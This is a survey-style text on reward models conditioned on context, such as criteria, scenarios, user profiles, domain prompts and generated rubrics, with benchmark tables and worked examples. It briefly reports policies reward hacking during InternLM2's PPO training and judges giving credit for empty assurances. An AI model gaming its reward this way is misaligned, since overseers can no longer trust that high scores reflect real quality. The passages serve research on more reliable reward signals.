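g = Σ p(z) g(z).

Hats mark the reward model's estimates, so its overall gap is ĝ = Σ p̂(z) ĝ(z). To find the error, they subtract ĝ from g, then add and subtract Σ p(z) ĝ(z):

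g − ĝ = Σ p(z) [g(z) − ĝ(z)] + Σ ĝ(z) [p(z) − p̂(z)].

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, which gives the bound

|g − ĝ| ≤ Σ p(z) |g(z) − ĝ(z)| + Σ |ĝ(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum is the error from misjudging the responses within each context, and the second is the error from inferring the wrong context.

For example, a user asks what a p-value is. One response gives a plain explanation and the other a formal definition. A positive gap favours the plain explanation.

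| User | True probability | Estimated probability | True gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Statistician | 0.3 | 0.5 | −3 | −2 |

The true overall gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5, so the plain explanation is better on average. The estimate is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25, so the reward model prefers the formal definition. Its error is 0.75. The bound is higher:

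- misjudging the responses: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65
- inferring the wrong context: 1.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.70
- total: 1.35

The bound is loose here because the reward model underestimates both preferences. These errors shift the overall gap in opposite directions and almost cancel, leaving an error of only 0.05. The other 0.7 comes from the wrong probabilities. Correcting only the probabilities would give 0.45 and rank the responses correctly, while correcting only the gaps would give −0.5 and still favor the formal definition. The reward model therefore needs better information about who is asking.

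If a reward model judges accurately within each context, the remaining problem is to find the right context. How hard that is depends on how specific the context has to be. With no added context, there is nothing to infer, and all the difficulty lies in judging the responses. If the context simply named the preferred response, judging would be trivial, but finding the context would be as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. The bound doesn't prove that two steps produce a smaller error than one. It also assumes that the reward model's overall score is an average over contexts, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

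### Data in which the preference reverses

Pitis and colleagues built the RPR (reasonable preference reversal) datasets to train and test judgement within a context. The datasets contain over 20,000 tuples, each with a prompt, a context and a preference between two responses. The tuples come in pairs with the same prompt and responses but opposite preferences.

GPT-4 Turbo generated the data from 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, it proposed two criteria and two good responses, each better under a different criterion. Its instructions excluded direct opposites such as conciseness and detail. For each criterion, it then wrote a scenario, a short description of a situation that implies the criterion without stating it. It also checked its own proposals against a list of requirements and rejected most of the proposals. This left about a quarter of the prompts,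 10,167 for training and 1,000 for testing.

One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response is the one with verified nutritional facts and history under one criterion, and the one that considers the economic effect on the food industry under the other. The corresponding scenarios describe a school student with a project for a nutrition class and another preparing for a business competition. One response mentions vitamin C and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada in the 1960s, while the other discusses sales and supply chains. Both are only opening paragraphs, not the full essay the user asked for, but it is easy to see which one suits each student.

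These pairs supply the reversals that ordinary preference data lack. But the pizza example is easy to solve by matching words, since the response that wins under the economic criterion uses the word "economic" twice. Pitis and colleagues accepted easy comparisons in order to get reliable labels. They judged 100 examples of each kind without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

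### Training and accuracy

Pitis and colleagues made CARM by further training a public reward model with 7 billion parameters, built on Mistral. They used about 34,000 samples: 10,167 with an RPR criterion, 10,167 with an RPR scenario and 13,333 ordinary preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The ordinary pairs came with a vague context such as "Overall quality", presumably to preserve the model's general judgement. For each RPR prompt, they drew one of the two criteria and one of the two scenarios at random. Training therefore didn't always include both sides of a reversal, but the label still couldn't generally be predicted from the responses alone.

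The table shows accuracy with the added context. Multifaceted Bench is another team's dataset, in which the context is a system prompt.

| | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| CARM | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

Without the context, all four scored between 50% and 52%. A reward model that prefers the same response whatever the context also scores 50%. An accuracy of 74.9% on scenarios therefore means the original model reversed its ranking in roughly half of the pairs, assuming it was rarely wrong in both contexts. By the same estimate, CARM reversed its ranking in about 92% of pairs, and the reward model that Dou and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF did so in only 19%. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is slightly unfair,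 because it rated each response separately out of 10 and ties were broken at random.

Multifaceted Bench is the harder test of whether CARM learned a general skill, because its contexts look different from those in training. CARM gained 11 points on it. Another experiment suggests that the reversals were essential. Pitis and colleagues trained the same base model on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, which also have criteria, but ones that seldom change which response is better. Accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell to 64.1%. Some of CARM's gain on its own test, however, comes from familiarity with the format. A version trained on other data, including Multifaceted Bench's training set but nothing from RPR, reached 86.1% on the RPR scenarios, about halfway between the original model and CARM.

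On general preference data, adding a short standard for each category raised CARM's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.8% to 87.1%. This result is harder to interpret because some of the standards revealed which response was preferred. For dangerous requests, the standard was that the response refuses to respond in a dangerous way, which practically identifies the refusal as the winner.

CARM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' preferences, depends greatly on finding the right context. When GPT-4 wrote a plausible criterion from the prompt and the two responses, accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but a criterion written that way may just describe the winner. To address the same problem, InternLM2 sets standards by domain and CARMO writes them for each request.

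### Instructions that reward models ignore

A reward model that is accurate on sensible criteria may not follow a criterion that conflicts with ordinary quality. Pitis and colleagues tested this with two unusual instructions. The "nonsense" instruction calls for a response that makes no sense and a random rating, so agreement with the original labels should drop to 50%. The "negative" instruction asks for bad examples and tells the model to rate poor responses higher, so agreement should be as low as possible. The table gives the agreement on Chatbot Arena, then on Preference Bench, a comparison set with its own criteria.

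| | Nonsense | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral reward model | 66.7% / 80.8% | 64.8% / 50.5% |
| CARM | 53.5% / 54.2% | 51.8% / 29.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% / 73.8% | 69.8% / 86.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 45.2% / 28.9% | 35.2% / 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% / 49.3% | 39.3% / 30.9% |

Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with 88.3% of the Preference Bench labels without added context and with 86.5% under the negative instruction, so the request for bad examples had almost no effect. CARM did much better but was still far from a full reversal. Reversing every preference would have lowered its agreement with the Chatbot Arena labels from 77.2% without context to 22.8% under the negative instruction, but its agreement fell only to 51.8%.

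The nonsense test is harder to interpret because a model that follows a request for a nonsensical response should prefer the worse response. This could explain why Llama 3 70B Instruct fell well below 50%.

Newer judges have similar trouble with less absurd standards. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a written safety policy and asked them to classify users' requests as safe or unsafe. They then tested two variants of the policy. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and the other treated even neutral questions about a sensitive topic as unsafe. On a set of multilingual requests, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%. Removing the original policy hardly affected their accuracy, so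 they were evidently applying standards from their own training.

When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies, so they weren't simply bad at following definitions. Most of them also correctly applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, though several still flagged harmful requests that this policy allowed. The judges also used unfamiliar facts. When requests contained recent slang, explaining it raised their F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, by 0.06 on average.

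These experiments concern judges that classify requests, not reward models that rank responses, but they matter for anyone who writes a standard into a judge's prompt, because good agreement with human labels may only mean that the standard matches what the judge would have done anyway. A more adaptable judge would help, but as Alloula and colleagues point out, it is also more vulnerable to incorrect or irrelevant information.

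### Inferring a user's profile from past choices

A criterion written for one prompt is of little use for others, so Pitis and colleagues tested whether a description of the user would work for many prompts. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five one-paragraph user profiles. One describes a user who wants precise, practical information without padding, and another describes a user who prefers storytelling and poetic language. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the RPR test set from each user's perspective.

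With the full profile, CARM agreed with an average of 80.3% of these labels, compared with 70.7% for the original reward model. In practice, developers aren't given such a profile, so Pitis and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo infer one from a few of the user's choices. CARM then judged the test set with the inferred profile.

| | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 choices | From 32 choices | Full profile |
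|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five users | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| User who likes creative, narrative answers | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| User who wants practical, inclusive answers | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

On average, 32 choices provided about 85% of the benefit of the full profile. The gain was largest for the user who preferred creative answers, whose preferences CARM got wrong more than two thirds of the time by default. For the user who wanted practical and inclusive answers, even the full profile helped only moderately.

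The results also fit the conjectured trade-off. CARM was 98.5% accurate with a criterion for the specific prompt, 96.2% with a scenario and 80.3% with a profile that covers every prompt. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles, chose the preferred responses and then inferred the profiles from those choices. Real people are less consistent and their preferences may be harder to describe, so 32 choices could be too few to infer their profiles.

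The RPR data are all synthetic and mostly in English. They are also limited to single-turn conversations, so they don't show whether CARM's scores would reflect a standard that a user mentioned several turns earlier. Pitis and colleagues did not train a policy with CARM. Their evidence is strong at level 1, where the score should change with relevant context, but they have none at level 3.

### Training a policy on a stated principle

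In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) went beyond building a reward model and used it to train a policy. The reward model, also called RewardAnything, is generative and has 8 billion parameters. It takes a principle, a prompt and a list of responses, then generates its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 for training. Four large language models supplied the target rankings by consensus.

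Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on RABench, a benchmark with the other 50 principles and 1,002 rankings that human annotators had approved. It ranked 81.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and 82.5% for the much larger GPT-4.1. When they removed the principles from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 67.4%. The drop confirms that the principles matter, but 67.4% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so a reward model can predict many of these rankings without knowing the standard, unlike in the RPR data.

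A stated principle can also counteract a bias towards style. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong response is more detailed and polished, RewardAnything scored 84.4% when told to put factual accuracy before presentation. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% with the same instruction, so a capable language model can do much of this without special training.

Yu and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-8B as the policy, using GRPO on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They gave the reward model a single new principle, which was to favour refusals of harmful requests, penalise refusals of harmless ones and prefer gentle refusals that offer an alternative. According to the paper, the trained policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before, kept a high refusal rate for harmful ones and made more of those refusals constructive. GPT-4.1 also preferred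 the trained policy's general answers to those of the original model and of a policy trained with Skywork, a conventional reward model.

This is evidence at level 3, but it comes from only one policy and one principle. The comparison with Skywork doesn't isolate the effect of the principle, because the two reward models differ in many other ways. Training two policies with RewardAnything on the same prompts but under opposite principles would show more directly whether the stated standard determines what the policy learns.

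### In-Context Reward Adaptation

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes a model that reads some of a new person's choices and predicts the next one, without retraining or first inferring a written profile of the person's preferences. The model relies on in-context learning, the ability of a transformer to pick up a task from examples in its input.

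They describe each response by a list of numerical features, and each person by a list of weights θ for those features. If d is the difference between the features of two responses, the person's reward gap is g = d · θ. Each example gives the model a difference dᵢ and a choice cᵢ, which is 1 if the person picked the first response and −1 if they picked the second. For a new pair with difference d, the model computes

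m = average of cᵢdᵢ

predicted gap = mᵀUd.

The vector m summarises the person's choices. The matrix U, which the model learns in advance from many other people, converts this summary into an estimate of the person's weights.

Sun and colleagues prove that this can fail for some people even with unlimited examples, because choices depend non-linearly on the strength of a preference. Suppose someone gives accuracy a weight of 8 and brevity a weight of 2, and that the responses in each past comparison differed by one unit in just one of these features. The person chose the more accurate response almost every time when accuracy differed, and the shorter one 88% of the time when brevity differed. Up to a common factor, m is then 1.00 for accuracy and 0.76 (88% minus 12%) for brevity. If U treats the two features alike, the model gives brevity about three quarters of the weight it gives accuracy,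 although the person gives it only a quarter.

Now one response is one unit more accurate than the other but two units longer. The true gap is 8 − 4 = 4 in favour of the more accurate response, but the model compares 1.00 with 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 and picks the shorter one.

Sun and colleagues conclude that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is fundamentally impossible, even for expressive transformers, but their theorem covers only a one-layer transformer that applies a fixed linear map to the average. In the example, a model that could compute log(0.88/0.12), which is about 2, would recover the weight on brevity from the choices. In practice, though, a few dozen choices aren't enough to distinguish a weight of 8 from one of 20, because the person would almost always choose the same way in both cases.

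Their solution is to record how long people take to choose, since people usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap g, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. This implies

average choice = tanh(g/2)

average time = tanh(g/2) / (2g).

Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 2g, where g is the gap. For a gap of 1, the averages are 0.46 and 0.23, so the ratio is 2. For a gap of 4, they are 0.96 and 0.12, so the ratio is 8. Because the ratio is proportional to the gap, a linear map can recover the weights of anyone, including people unlike those in the training data. The proof requires averages over many people who have the same preferences and answer the same questions.

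Sun and colleagues first tested this on simulated people. They trained the one-layer model and a small version of GPT-2 on two groups, then tested both models on new people from those groups and on people from a third group.

| | Same groups | Third group |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, choices only | 93.6% | 78.3% |
| One-layer model, with response times | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
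| GPT-2, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Using response times greatly improved accuracy on the unfamiliar group but reduced it by 2 to 6 points on the familiar ones. The simulation generated the response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the proof assumes, so these results provide little evidence about real people.

The other test used an existing experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food at random from the pair they picked. The features came from each person's ratings of the foods. With 16 examples from people outside the training group, response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%, almost matching the 71.0% for people like those in the training data. With only four examples, they raised it from 58.1% to 60.5%.

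Sun and colleagues did not score any responses from a language model or train a policy. Applying the method to a chatbot would require features that capture what people care about in a text, which are much harder to define than ratings of food. People also need time to read long answers before comparing them, so response times would depend on length as well as on the strength of the preference. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be difficult to measure reliably, and suggest looking for other signals of how strongly people prefer one response.

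## InternLM2 and CARMO: standards set by domain or written for each request

CARM follows a stated standard fairly well, but developers have to supply it. They can write a few standards in advance, one for each kind of request, or have a language model write new criteria every time. InternLM2, a 2024 family of open language models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners, used one reward model with a different system prompt for each domain. CARMO, a 2024 project from researchers at Microsoft, generates criteria for each request. It is separate from CARM despite the similar name.

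### One reward model for conflicting preferences

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One response names the gases that form, and the other only says to keep the products apart. Annotators judging helpfulness may prefer the first, while those judging harmlessness may prefer the second. If both labels are in the same dataset, a reward model can't fit them unless its input indicates which criterion each label is based on.

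Cai, Cao and colleagues (*InternLM2 Technical Report*, 2024) note that Meta's Llama 2 avoided such conflicts with separate reward models, which makes training more expensive. They used a single reward model and placed a system prompt before each conversation to indicate which kind of preference applied. Because they built the reward model from a chat model that already followed instructions, they expected it to follow these prompts too. The training data contained up to 2.4 million preference pairs from dialogue, articles, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and formatted output.

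Many of these pairs are easy, so Cai and colleagues changed the loss to concentrate on the hard ones. If P is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct preference, then

ranking loss = −(1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½))² · log P.

The squared factor is 1 when the model prefers the wrong response and shrinks towards 0 as the model becomes confident in the right one.

| Reward gap | P | Ordinary loss | InternLM2 loss |
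|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

The loss may also help the model use context. Pairs that the model can judge from the responses alone soon become easy and then hardly affect training, much as in the selection method of Mao and colleagues. But the loss reduces the weight of easy pairs whether or not they are easy for a good reason, and Cai and colleagues did not measure whether it improves the use of context.

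A second term keeps every score s between −5 and 5:

penalty = −[log(s + 5) + log(5 − s)].

This term has a weight of 0.02 in the loss. It is meant to keep scores on a similar scale when developers retrain the reward model, so that they don't have to readjust PPO. It also pulls each pair of scores towards zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't do.

### Accuracy with and without the system prompts

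Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the mixed data twice, once with the system prompts and once without.

| Test data | Without | With | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue, first set | 73.3% | 75.1% | 1.8 |
| Helpful dialogue, second set | 64.5% | 67.0% | 2.5 |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.5% | 73.2% | 0.7 |
| Summaries | 68.3% | 75.4% | 7.1 |
| Reddit replies (SHP) | 69.2% | 75.8% | 6.5 |
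| Mathematics | 72.1% | 77.2% | 5.1 |

The system prompts helped on every dataset, but least on harmlessness, even though they were motivated by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. That conflict is real, since UltraRM, another team's reward model, scored 75.0% on the first set of helpful dialogue but 37.0% on harmless dialogue, well below guessing. But the model trained without system prompts already scored 72.5% on harmless dialogue, probably because dangerous requests are easy to recognise.

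The large gain on SHP may have a different cause. SHP's labels reflect the votes of Reddit users, whose voting habits are hard to guess from a question. The system prompt may therefore identify the group whose taste the reward model should predict, which is closer to naming the dataset than to stating a standard. The published comparison doesn't test whether the ranking of the same two responses reverses when the harmless prompt replaces the helpful one.

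### How the scores entered policy training

During PPO, a program added the system prompt for the relevant domain to each request and response before the reward model scored them. The policy did not receive this prompt, so it had to infer from the request which standard would apply. Training used about 200,000 requests and ran in three rounds. Conditioning evidently did not prevent reward hacking by itself, since after each round Cai and colleagues looked for new forms of it and corrected the reward model with 20 to 100 preference pairs that illustrated them. Annotators also compared responses from policies at different stages of training.

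Reinforcement learning raised the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.0% to 21.8%. It also lowered the policy's score from 48.7% to 42.2% on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as including required keywords. Cai and colleagues report no policy trained with a reward model that lacked the system prompts, so these results are not evidence that conditioning the reward model on those prompts helps. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 could equally come from the preference data or the repeated corrections.

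### CARMO: criteria written for each request

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) argue in *CARMO* that fixed standards make reward hacking more likely. In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe, and a policy whose reward favours bullet points produces a tidy outline instead.

CARMO calls a language model twice. In the first call, the model receives only the request and lists the factors a person would use to judge a response. It has to phrase each factor as a detailed question and may consider length only if the request specifies it. In the second call, the model receives the request, these factors and one or two responses. It writes feedback and either names the better of two responses or gives a single response a score from 1 to 10.

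The paper describes the result as a weighted sum,

S = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ,

where sⱼ is the score on criterion j and βⱼ its weight. The published prompts never ask for weights, however. The judge decides for itself how much each criterion counts, so the criteria are explicit but the trade-offs between them are not.

A cheaper version of CARMO writes the criteria and the verdict in one call. With GPT-4o as the judge, separate calls gave better results in almost every part of RewardBench. Gupta and colleagues attribute the improvement to applying the same criteria to every response. Criteria written before the judge receives the responses also can't be tailored to favour one of them.

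To reduce the cost further, CARMO distills the method by training small models to imitate a large one. GPT-4 wrote five criteria, feedback and a score for each example in an existing dataset, and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters learned to reproduce both the criteria and the evaluations. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the small models scored 81.1% and 83.8%, compared with 89.9% for GPT-4 using CARMO. GPT-4 wrote the training criteria with access to a reference answer, which an ordinary request doesn't include.

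### A coding request and a grieving user

One of CARMO's published examples is a request for a Rust function that joins a list of strings into one. The first response joins them directly, and the second puts a space before each string.

InternLM2's method would add the system prompt for code, which could rank correctness above a friendly tone. That prompt couldn't prohibit extra spaces, because it also covers requests that require them. The reward model might still infer from the request that extra spaces are wrong here, but the stated standard wouldn't help.

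CARMO generated seven criteria, covering correctness, function signature, input handling, output format, efficiency, Rust conventions and error handling. The judge found that the spaces violated two of them and chose the first response. It also marked both responses down for omitting the signature, which doesn't affect the comparison but would lower both scores if the judge rated each response separately. According to the judge's feedback, the first response met six criteria and the second met three. If the criteria had equal weight, the second response would get 43% of the credit even though its function returns the wrong string for any non-empty list. Neither method can account for the project's own conventions unless the request includes them, so other researchers base the criteria on an inspection of the repository.

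A user seeking emotional support might write, "My hamster died this morning. Please don't give me advice, I just want to talk about her." InternLM2's method would probably use the same dialogue prompt for this message as for a question about how to dispose of a dead hamster. Practical steps are right for the user who asks about disposal, but this user asked not to get advice. CARMO could write the criterion "Does the response avoid giving advice?" Its published criteria for the disposal question include sensitivity to the owner's feelings. The judge remarked that the practical response could be more empathetic, but sensibly preferred it to a refusal.

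Criteria are less reliable for distinguishing sympathy from stock phrases. "I'm so sorry, that must be very hard" could pass a test for empathy without mentioning the hamster. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls the general problem vacuous credit: a judge gives a high score for empty assurances even though the required content is missing. Removing the undeserved credit can change whether GRPO reinforces or discourages a response.

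### The theoretical argument

Gupta and colleagues support their method with two theorems about linear reward models, which add up weighted criteria. According to the first, if two models have the same number of criteria but only one has criteria that all correlate with true quality, that model has the smaller error.

This largely assumes that a language model writes relevant criteria, which is what needs to be shown. It also requires an assumption about how informative those criteria are. For independent criteria, the share of the variation in quality that remains unexplained is 1 minus the sum of their squared correlations with quality. One criterion with a correlation of 0.9 and one useless criterion leave 19% unexplained, while two relevant criteria with correlations of 0.1 each leave 98%.

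The second theorem is that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true reward that the list can't predict at all. For example, the single criterion "Is the drink calming?" gives camomile tea 1 and espresso −1. If half the users want to sleep and half want to stay awake, calming drinks are wrong as often as they are right, so the correlation between the score and the true reward is zero.

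But a fixed criterion can refer to the request, as in "Does the drink do what the user wants?", which is right for both groups. The theorem constructs a reward for which a given list fails, whereas a developer looks for a list that fits people's existing preferences. Gupta and colleagues offer the theorems as insight into possible failures, not as proof that fixed criteria do badly in practice.

### Benchmark results

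The most informative comparison on RewardBench uses the same judge and changes only the criteria. The fixed prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail for every request. Each cell below gives the accuracy with the fixed prompt, then with CARMO.

| Judge | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% / 82.4% | 89.5% / 90.4% | 95.7% / 96.9% |
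| GPT-4 | 79.9% / 78.0% | 87.7% / 88.3% | 95.1% / 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.7% / 69.2% | 87.3% / 89.2% | 94.4% / 96.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6% / 69.0% | 80.8% / 83.1% | 94.7% / 95.5% |

The gains are mostly one or two points. The paper's main table lists 85.7% for GPT-4o mini with CARMO on hard chat, but the detailed results for the six parts of that section average 69.0%. The other hard chat figures match their averages, so 85.7% is probably a mistake.

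Gupta and colleagues also tried a prompt with no list of factors, in which the judge only had to pick the response that followed the instruction better. Llama 3.1 70B scored 73.9% on hard chat with this prompt, higher than with either list. Criteria can therefore make a capable judge worse, as later researchers also found.

### Policies trained on CARMO's labels

To test CARMO's effect on policies, Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo use it to relabel the UltraFeedback data. They trained policies on the original and the new labels with DPO and with SWEPO, a related method that learns from several responses to each prompt. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the plain win rate.

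| Policy | Original labels | CARMO labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 16.6% / 13.8% | 18.0% / 16.3% |
| Mistral 7B, SWEPO | 20.3% / 14.9% | 22.6% / 21.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 16.9% / 14.1% | 19.3% / 17.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, SWEPO | 18.9% / 15.3% | 22.2% / 19.5% |

CARMO's labels produced better policies in all four cases, and scores on two other benchmarks also rose. Unlike the InternLM2 results, these come from a direct comparison of policies. However, they don't isolate the effect of the generated criteria, because the original labels came from an earlier GPT-4 and a different prompt. Relabeling the data using GPT-4 Turbo with a fixed list of criteria would have isolated that effect. AlpacaEval 2 also uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge, so the policies may partly have learned that model's preferences. The plain win rate rose more than the length-controlled one in every case, which suggests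 that the new labels also encouraged longer answers.

### When the standard is wrong

Both methods can score responses by the wrong standard. If a program classifies "My code keeps crashing and I'm terrified of losing my job" as a coding request, InternLM2's reward model scores every response by the standard for code. Sampling more responses doesn't help, because it only improves the answer to the part about code.

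Generated criteria can go wrong when they follow the request too literally. In another of CARMO's examples, the request is for "Technology's full legal history". The criteria covered comprehensiveness, chronological order and sources, but not whether such a history is possible. One response explained why it wasn't and suggested a narrower topic. The judge preferred the other response, a short overview that began with the invention of writing.

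A good criterion doesn't help if the judge applies it badly. For a question about how many songs people have recorded throughout history, CARMO's criteria included accuracy. Its judge still preferred an answer that multiplied 100 million songs a year by 3,500 years, calling it the more reasonable estimate, although sound recording began only in the 19th century. The judge with the fixed list chose the same answer.

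A faulty domain prompt affects every request in its domain, while a faulty generated list affects only one. But people can read and correct a dozen domain prompts, which they can't do for 100,000 generated lists. The lists may also differ each time the model writes them, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

### What later work found about generated criteria

The results from 2024 are mainly of historical interest because they come from older judges and small policies. Later researchers have used rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria, directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions. A fixed list with items such as "response is concise" did worse than rubrics written for each question, though the fixed list also gave every item the same weight.

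They then trained policies on 3,500 medical prompts and tested them on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric generated without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric generated with a reference answer | 35.9% |
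| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

CARMO's two-call version writes criteria from the request alone, as in the third row. Rubrics written this way were much better than an overall rating but no better than a reference answer, so part of the benefit in the fourth row comes from knowing a good answer. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics.

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 questions with an average of 11 criteria each. Training with rubrics written for each question produced better policies on average than training with one general rubric, but the general rubric did better on HealthBench and on a writing benchmark.

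The evidence on ranking responses is even more mixed. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it used rubrics it wrote itself. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), also cites a drop for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, from 55.6% to 42.9%. But in *RubricBench* (2026), self-generated rubrics raised DeepSeek-v3.2 from 38.8% to 57.8%. Rubrics written by people added roughly another 26 points, so the judges could apply good criteria but often failed to write them.

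*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the disagreement. On broad preference benchmarks, a judge's overall impression is already accurate, and replacing it with a mediocre list of criteria makes the judgments worse. Self-generated criteria lowered a judge's average from 87.0 to 78.5, while criteria learned from data kept it at 87.2. Skywork, a conventional reward model, scored highest at 90.3. But on precise constraints, such as forbidden letters, the learned criteria scored 81.9 and Skywork 64.1. Criteria are therefore most useful when a request contains specific demands that an overall impression can miss.

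Better criteria won't help if judges don't follow them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 16.8% of verdicts changed for responses from one language model, and 32.2% for responses from another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but such faults are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

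### Choosing between fixed and generated standards

A fixed standard suits qualities that matter in nearly every request of the same type, such as honesty in dialogue or working code in programming. It takes little compute, and developers can test it before training. A generated standard is worth the extra compute when a request has requirements of its own, as the grieving user's did. If a program can verify those requirements, a judge isn't needed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines criteria written from the prompt with executable checks for hard constraints. For the Rust request, running the function on two short strings would answer the question about the extra spaces.

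Other recent methods filter the criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) drops a criterion or limits its weight if a response could satisfy it and still be wrong about the main question. "Follows Rust conventions" would fail this test, because the function with the extra spaces satisfies it. *Rubricon* also marks down a criterion, such as one requiring a particular Rust method, if a correct answer could fail it by using another valid approach.

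A criterion can also stop being useful during training, because under GRPO the policy learns nothing from a criterion that every response to a prompt satisfies. *RARE* (2026) replaces such criteria with new ones that address the remaining differences in quality, then rescores the same responses before updating the policy.

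## Long documents and conversations: where reward models lose the context

A criterion such as "Is the answer supported by the lease?" helps only if the judge can find the relevant clause, which may be one sentence in a hundred pages. A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once, and many windows now hold 128,000 tokens (128K) or more. But a document can fit into the window and still have little effect on the verdict. Two benchmarks from Soochow University measure this. One tests judgements of answers about long documents, and the other tests judgements of the notes a language model keeps while it reads.

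### Building Long-RewardBench

In *LONGRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Long-RewardBench, from existing long-context tasks, each with a question, a document and a reference answer. Several language models answered each question, and an automatic metric scored their responses against the reference to determine which counts as better. The benchmark has 1,900 items from seven areas, including questions about documents, summaries, citations, code and safety. In 1,000 items the judge picks the better of two responses, and in the other 900 it ranks two, three or four responses.

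In half the pairs, the responses come from two different models. In the other half, one model wrote both, and Tang and colleagues got the worse response by damaging the model's input. They removed passages that contained the answer, cut off part of the text, or inserted thousands of tokens of distracting material. This design is sensible because a response written without the decisive passage can be just as fluent as one written with it.

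### Accuracy by length

Tang and colleagues first tested four generative reward models, which give their verdicts as text, on document questions and synthetic reasoning puzzles. Most did well with fewer than 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, and none recovered consistently at greater lengths. The results for all pairs in the benchmark are more varied.

| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
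|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Con-J 7B | 65.4% | 27.4% | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

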